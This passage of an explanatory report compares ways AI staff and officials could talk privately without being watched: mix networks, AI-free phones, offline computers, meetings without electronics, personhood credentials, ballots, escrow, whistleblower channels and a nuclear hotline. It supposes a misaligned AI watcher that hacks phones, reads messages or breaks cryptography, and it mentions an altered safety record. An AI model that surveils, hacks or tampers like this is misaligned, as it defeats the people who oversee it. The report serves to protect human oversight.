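*Echomix* (Infeld, Stainton and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in Loopix. Dummy messages go to providers at random, but real messages always go to the recipient's provider, so an observer may notice extra traffic there when the recipient is in a regular conversation. In Echomix, the sender leaves the message with a storage service on the far side of the network, and the recipient collects it later. Both steps look like dummy traffic to an observer. The design also accounts for the possibility that one of the user's contacts is an informer. For example, it avoids automatic read receipts, which could show the informer when the user's phone was online. A few working systems already use the software.

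The largest mix network based on Loopix is Nym, whose operator sells access through a VPN app. *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (2026) describes its five layers: an entry gateway, three layers of mix servers, and an exit gateway. Nym (2026) says it has thousands of users and admits that the mix network is "simply too slow for everyday usage". It plans to let people route one app's traffic, such as Signal's, through the mix network while everything else takes a faster route, which would suit the engineer well.

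Nym's anonymity is imperfect. *MixMatch* matched about a quarter of traffic flows on the live network at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a user's post in *Traffic confirmation against Nym* cites a later study that reported matching almost all flows. Cao and Green (2026) found in *Analysis and Attacks on the Reputation System of Nym* that an attacker with a few cheap servers can make good ones look unreliable in Nym's reliability ratings. This may let the attacker gain control of part of the network.

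If an attacker ran a tenth of the servers in each of three mix layers and apps chose servers at random, one packet in 1,000 would pass only through the attacker's servers and get no protection from mixing. Someone who sent 1,000 packets would have about a 63% chance of sending at least one such packet.

A mix network protects best against a government that monitors the internet. It doesn't protect messages on the sender's or recipient's phone, and an employer could still notice that a phone on the office Wi-Fi was connecting to a mix network such as Nym.

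### Phones, offline computers and rooms

The simplest way to protect the endpoint is to use a phone with no AI assistant, such as an old model or a new one with the assistant removed and very few apps. This is cheap and needs nobody's permission. At the 5% risk per phone assumed earlier, a group of ten has about a 60% chance of staying unobserved. If plainer phones reduced the risk to 1%, that chance would rise to about 90%, but the 1% is a guess. A single member who asks an assistant to summarise the group's chat would still expose everyone in it, and a software update could reinstall the assistant.

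A computer that never connects to any network protects documents better. Many newspapers use one as part of SecureDrop, a system for receiving files from anonymous sources. The source uploads files over Tor, and the newspaper's server stores them encrypted. A journalist then carries them on a USB stick or disc to the offline computer, which holds the only key. An AI that could read everything on the newsroom's network would see only encrypted files. The weak point is the USB stick or disc. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is thought to have reached its offline targets on USB sticks. Carrying files by hand is also too slow for a conversation.

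An in-person meeting without electronics avoids phones, the network and the messaging service. US officials already discuss secrets in special rooms and leave their phones outside. Everyone in the room can see who else is there and hear what they agree to, which creates common knowledge. Nobody needs proof that the others are human.

An AI with no camera or microphone nearby would probably learn nothing of what was said at an in-person meeting until someone typed up the minutes. But meeting is too slow for officials who have to act within hours, and anyone in the room may be an informer. If ten phones that are usually on all go silent at the same time, the phone company's records may reveal the meeting, so it would be better to leave them at home, switched on. A ban on electronics now has to cover watches, earbuds and glasses, and perhaps a hearing aid that somebody needs.

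### Proof that a participant is human

People who can't meet in person may not know who they are messaging. Ten anonymous supporters might be ten engineers, one informer with ten accounts, or an AI. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else.

An issuer, such as a tax office, would check that each applicant was a real person who had not already received a credential from it. The person's phone would later use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it held a valid credential without revealing which one. The person would have a different pseudonym on each website. The websites and the issuer could not link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if they pooled their records.

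The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or forge modern cryptography. The cryptography looks a little less certain since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that their models had found weaknesses in some of it.

In a poll of staff at an AI company, such a credential would limit an informer to one vote but wouldn't keep them out. It also wouldn't show that a voter worked for the company. Only the employer could easily certify that, and it might refuse or keep a list of everyone who asked. Ten people who know each other would do better to hand out paper voting codes in person.

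The credential also would not keep AI out of a conversation. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a person can verify an account and then hand it to an AI, and they expect people to do this for money if one credential works for many accounts. They also warn that a hostile government might deny credentials to dissidents. They recommend having several issuers so that no single one has too much power.

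Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the one-per-person rule itself. He also favours several kinds of ID, according to Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks*. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’* quotes his reason, that people who use a pseudonym usually need a second account. If they can have only one, they may end up doing everything under "a single public identity".

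*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that some people have no iris to scan, and that an error in a biometric record can exclude someone permanently because people can't replace their irises. People also can't freely refuse to enrol if there is no other way to use a service.

### Secret ballots

Like a secret ballot, the ten engineers' sealed poll hides how people vote but not who took part. Running the poll on paper costs almost nothing. Unlike in many online polls, voters can't prove afterwards how they voted, so a boss can't demand proof.

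Evidence from Chile, which introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, suggests that ballot secrecy matters a great deal when an employer is watching. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that, before the reform, right-wing parties allied with landowners did much better in places where many farm workers depended on their landlords. After it, that difference disappeared.

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board runs secret ballots on whether to form a union. To get a ballot, organisers normally need signatures from 30% of the workers concerned, and the board doesn't show these to the employer. This protects workers while they are still finding out who agrees. But the vote decides who will bargain over pay and conditions, and cannot stop a company from training a model.

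In a small group, the total can reveal how individuals voted. If an organiser announces that ten out of ten engineers said yes, the chief executive knows how each of them voted. If eight said yes, he has an 80% chance of being right when he guesses that a particular engineer did. The organiser could announce only that at least six said yes, but the chief executive would still know that each engineer more likely than not did. Counting votes by hand keeps AI out of the process, while an online poll is only as private as the server and the devices people use to vote.

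### Information escrow

Whoever organises a ballot has to reveal that there is something to vote on. Information escrow helps a person who is afraid to go first. In 2012 Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a victim of sexual harassment could leave a complaint with a third party, which would pass it on only if others complained about the same person.

Callisto, a US nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault, built such a system. Cryptographers designed a version in which even the people who run it can't read an entry until it matches another. Put simply, each entry contains one point on a secret line determined by who is accused. It takes two points to work out the line, so an entry stays unreadable until another names the same person.

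Suppose the line is y = 3x + 7, and 7 is the key to the entries. One survivor's entry contains the point (2, 13), which isn't enough to work out the key. A second survivor names the same man, and her entry contains (5, 22). The system can now work out the slope, (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and then the key, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. With the key, a lawyer can get the survivors' contact details and talk to each of them about what to do. Callisto reported that about 15% of people who used matching in its early years found a match.

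For AI staff, the escrow could match complaints about the same model or safety test, but this is only a proposal so far. The main difficulty is that few people may have seen the problem. Suppose each witness has a 20% chance of filing a complaint, independently of the others. The chance that at least two will file is about 62% with ten witnesses, but only about 10% with three.

A chief executive could also file a false complaint about his own company's model to see who else had complained. An independent lawyer should therefore receive the matches and check them before telling any complainant about the others.

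### Whistleblower channels for AI staff

The engineer eventually has to tell somebody with the power to act. She can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send a report and documents to the AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. A secure inbox lets her answer follow-up questions without giving her name. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that the tool opened at the end of November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, among others. Members of the public have to use a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details.

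An anonymous inbox doesn't protect her if her employer works out who sent the report, which it might if only four people knew about the altered record. She would then need legal protection from retaliation. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that this protection would start only in August 2026. According to AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, people who reported earlier might have been protected if what they reported also broke certain other EU laws. AIWI also says insiders in the United States may qualify for protection through the SEC, the US financial regulator.

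California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. In their regular briefings to company leaders, these developers must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

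The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the altered record by chance might not qualify. It covers reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't cover asking an ordinary colleague "Did your copy change too?" or contacting an outside evaluator such as METR. Other laws may protect some of these conversations, but the engineer would need a lawyer to tell her which.

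A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would explicitly protect people who develop or deploy AI anywhere in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed it as in committee in June 2026.

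Apart from the internal reporting that California's law covers, these channels send reports to a government, so they help least when officials themselves are misusing AI. They also depend on the regulator not using the suspect model to translate or summarise those reports.

### A crisis line between governments

Governments have relied on dedicated lines in emergencies since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China and would have needed a similar line.

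CATALINK is a proposed hotline for the leaders of nuclear-armed states, first set out in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes its three parts. A leader would type a message on a simple device called the Puck. The Broker, an interface between the device and the available networks, would choose a route. One route would be a permanent mesh network that uses several radio frequencies, so a message could still get through if some frequencies failed. Messages would arrive within minutes.

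Under CATALINK, each government would build its own devices from open designs, using suppliers it trusts. The software is very short, so experts can check every line, and the designers intend to prove mathematically that the system works correctly. These are sensible precautions against an AI that is good at finding flaws in complicated programs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* mentions AI-generated fake audio and video as a threat to crisis communication. Text messages avoid the problem of faked voices and faces, but the recipient still needs to be sure who is typing.

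The project has published prototype code and has Swiss and German support, but it needs most nuclear-armed states to take part and is still seeking their backing. Its security would also depend on how officials used it. If a president's staff drafted a message with an AI assistant before typing it into the Puck, the assistant would have access to the text.

### The proposals against the three watchers

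The table assumes that people use each channel carefully and away from their employer's devices.

| Proposal | Stage | Against a government | Against company leaders | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix network | In use on a small scale, with newer designs in development | Good against network monitoring, poor if police seize a phone | Good | Good unless the AI can read a phone |
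| Phone without an AI assistant | In use | Weak, because police can seize or hack it | Fair, because they can ask to see it | Fair, because it may hack the phone or read the recipient's |
| Offline computer | In use | Fair, until police seize it | Good | Good, except when someone moves files |
| Meeting without electronics | In use | Fair, because of informers and location records | Good, unless someone present tells them | Good, unless it controls nearby cameras |
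| Personhood credential | Mostly on paper | Weak if the government controls the issuers | Fair, because it hides names but admits informers | Weak, because a person can lend it an account |
| Secret ballot | In use for elections and unions | Good while courts protect it | Good if outsiders count the votes | Good on paper, weak online |
| Information escrow | In use for sexual assault, on paper for AI | Fair, because officials may pressure the lawyer | Good if a lawyer screens out false complaints | Fair, because it may read a complaint as someone types it |
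| AI whistleblower channel | In use in the EU and California, with a US federal bill pending | Weak if the same government is misusing AI | Fair, because they may guess who reported | Fair, unless the regulator's own AI reads the reports |
| CATALINK | Prototype | Fair against foreign governments, no use to citizens | Not designed for this | Good if no AI helps write the messages |

People can combine these channels. The ten engineers could meet once in a park, exchange phone numbers and compare their Signal codes, then talk on plain phones and vote on paper. If they agreed the model was dangerous, they could report it through the EU tool from a computer none of them used for work. This would cost a few hundred pounds and take an afternoon. An official who had to reach a hundred companies would need to set up something similar long before an emergency.

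### Keeping plotters out

Everything the engineers could do in that park would also help ten people planning to steal a model. Such a group can already meet there and use Signal, so a new channel would help them less than it first seems. But a company or government that built one would have a duty to make abuse harder. It could do this in several ways, some of which would allow the channel to be monitored again.

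The organisers could limit membership to groups such as safety staff, board members and regulators. Loopix's providers can already check who their users are, limit how much they send and cut them off. Limiting membership would keep out strangers but not a thief on the safety team. It would also create a list of members, which wouldn't by itself reveal what they said, but a watcher could use it to decide whom to follow, and whoever controlled it could remove critics. Infeld and colleagues criticise Loopix for making the provider a single point of failure. An anonymous credential could let members prove that they belong without giving their names each time, though the issuer would still know who was eligible.

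A quorum can prevent one person from misusing the channel. For example, a data centre could accept an emergency shutdown order only if three of five named officials had signed it. The officials could still discuss the order in private, so this requirement would not expose their discussion to monitoring.

Requiring a quorum to decrypt messages is much riskier. Suppose five trustees each hold part of a key, and any three parts are enough to read the channel. If a watcher has a 5% chance of compromising each trustee independently, the chance of compromising at least three is only about 0.1%. But a government could order all five to cooperate, or an AI might find one flaw in the phones they all use, and either would let the watcher read the channel.

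Publishing a channel's messages after a delay would discourage abuse, because members would eventually have to answer for what they said. If they were planning to shut down an AI, they could safely publish the discussion after the shutdown. Publication would be more dangerous for members who might still face retaliation, and the delay may not reassure them. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that committee members then became less willing to voice disagreement, even though their jobs were relatively secure. A watcher could also steal the stored record and read everything before publication. Members could reduce this risk by keeping the record on paper in a safe.

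The effect of court access depends on what the court can order. A judge could require a named member to testify or hand over a phone, as judges already can in other investigations. An employer or an AI that can't get a court order would gain no access this way, but members would have no protection from a government that controls its judges. A permanent key for the courts would recreate the problems of key escrow, because anyone who stole it could read every conversation.

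The organisers could also limit the channel to short text messages. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte. If each member could send only a megabyte a day, one person would need about 2,700 years to smuggle the model out, and ten people about 270. A thief could still use the channel to plan the theft, but would have to move the model by another route, where the company could watch for it without reading anyone's messages.
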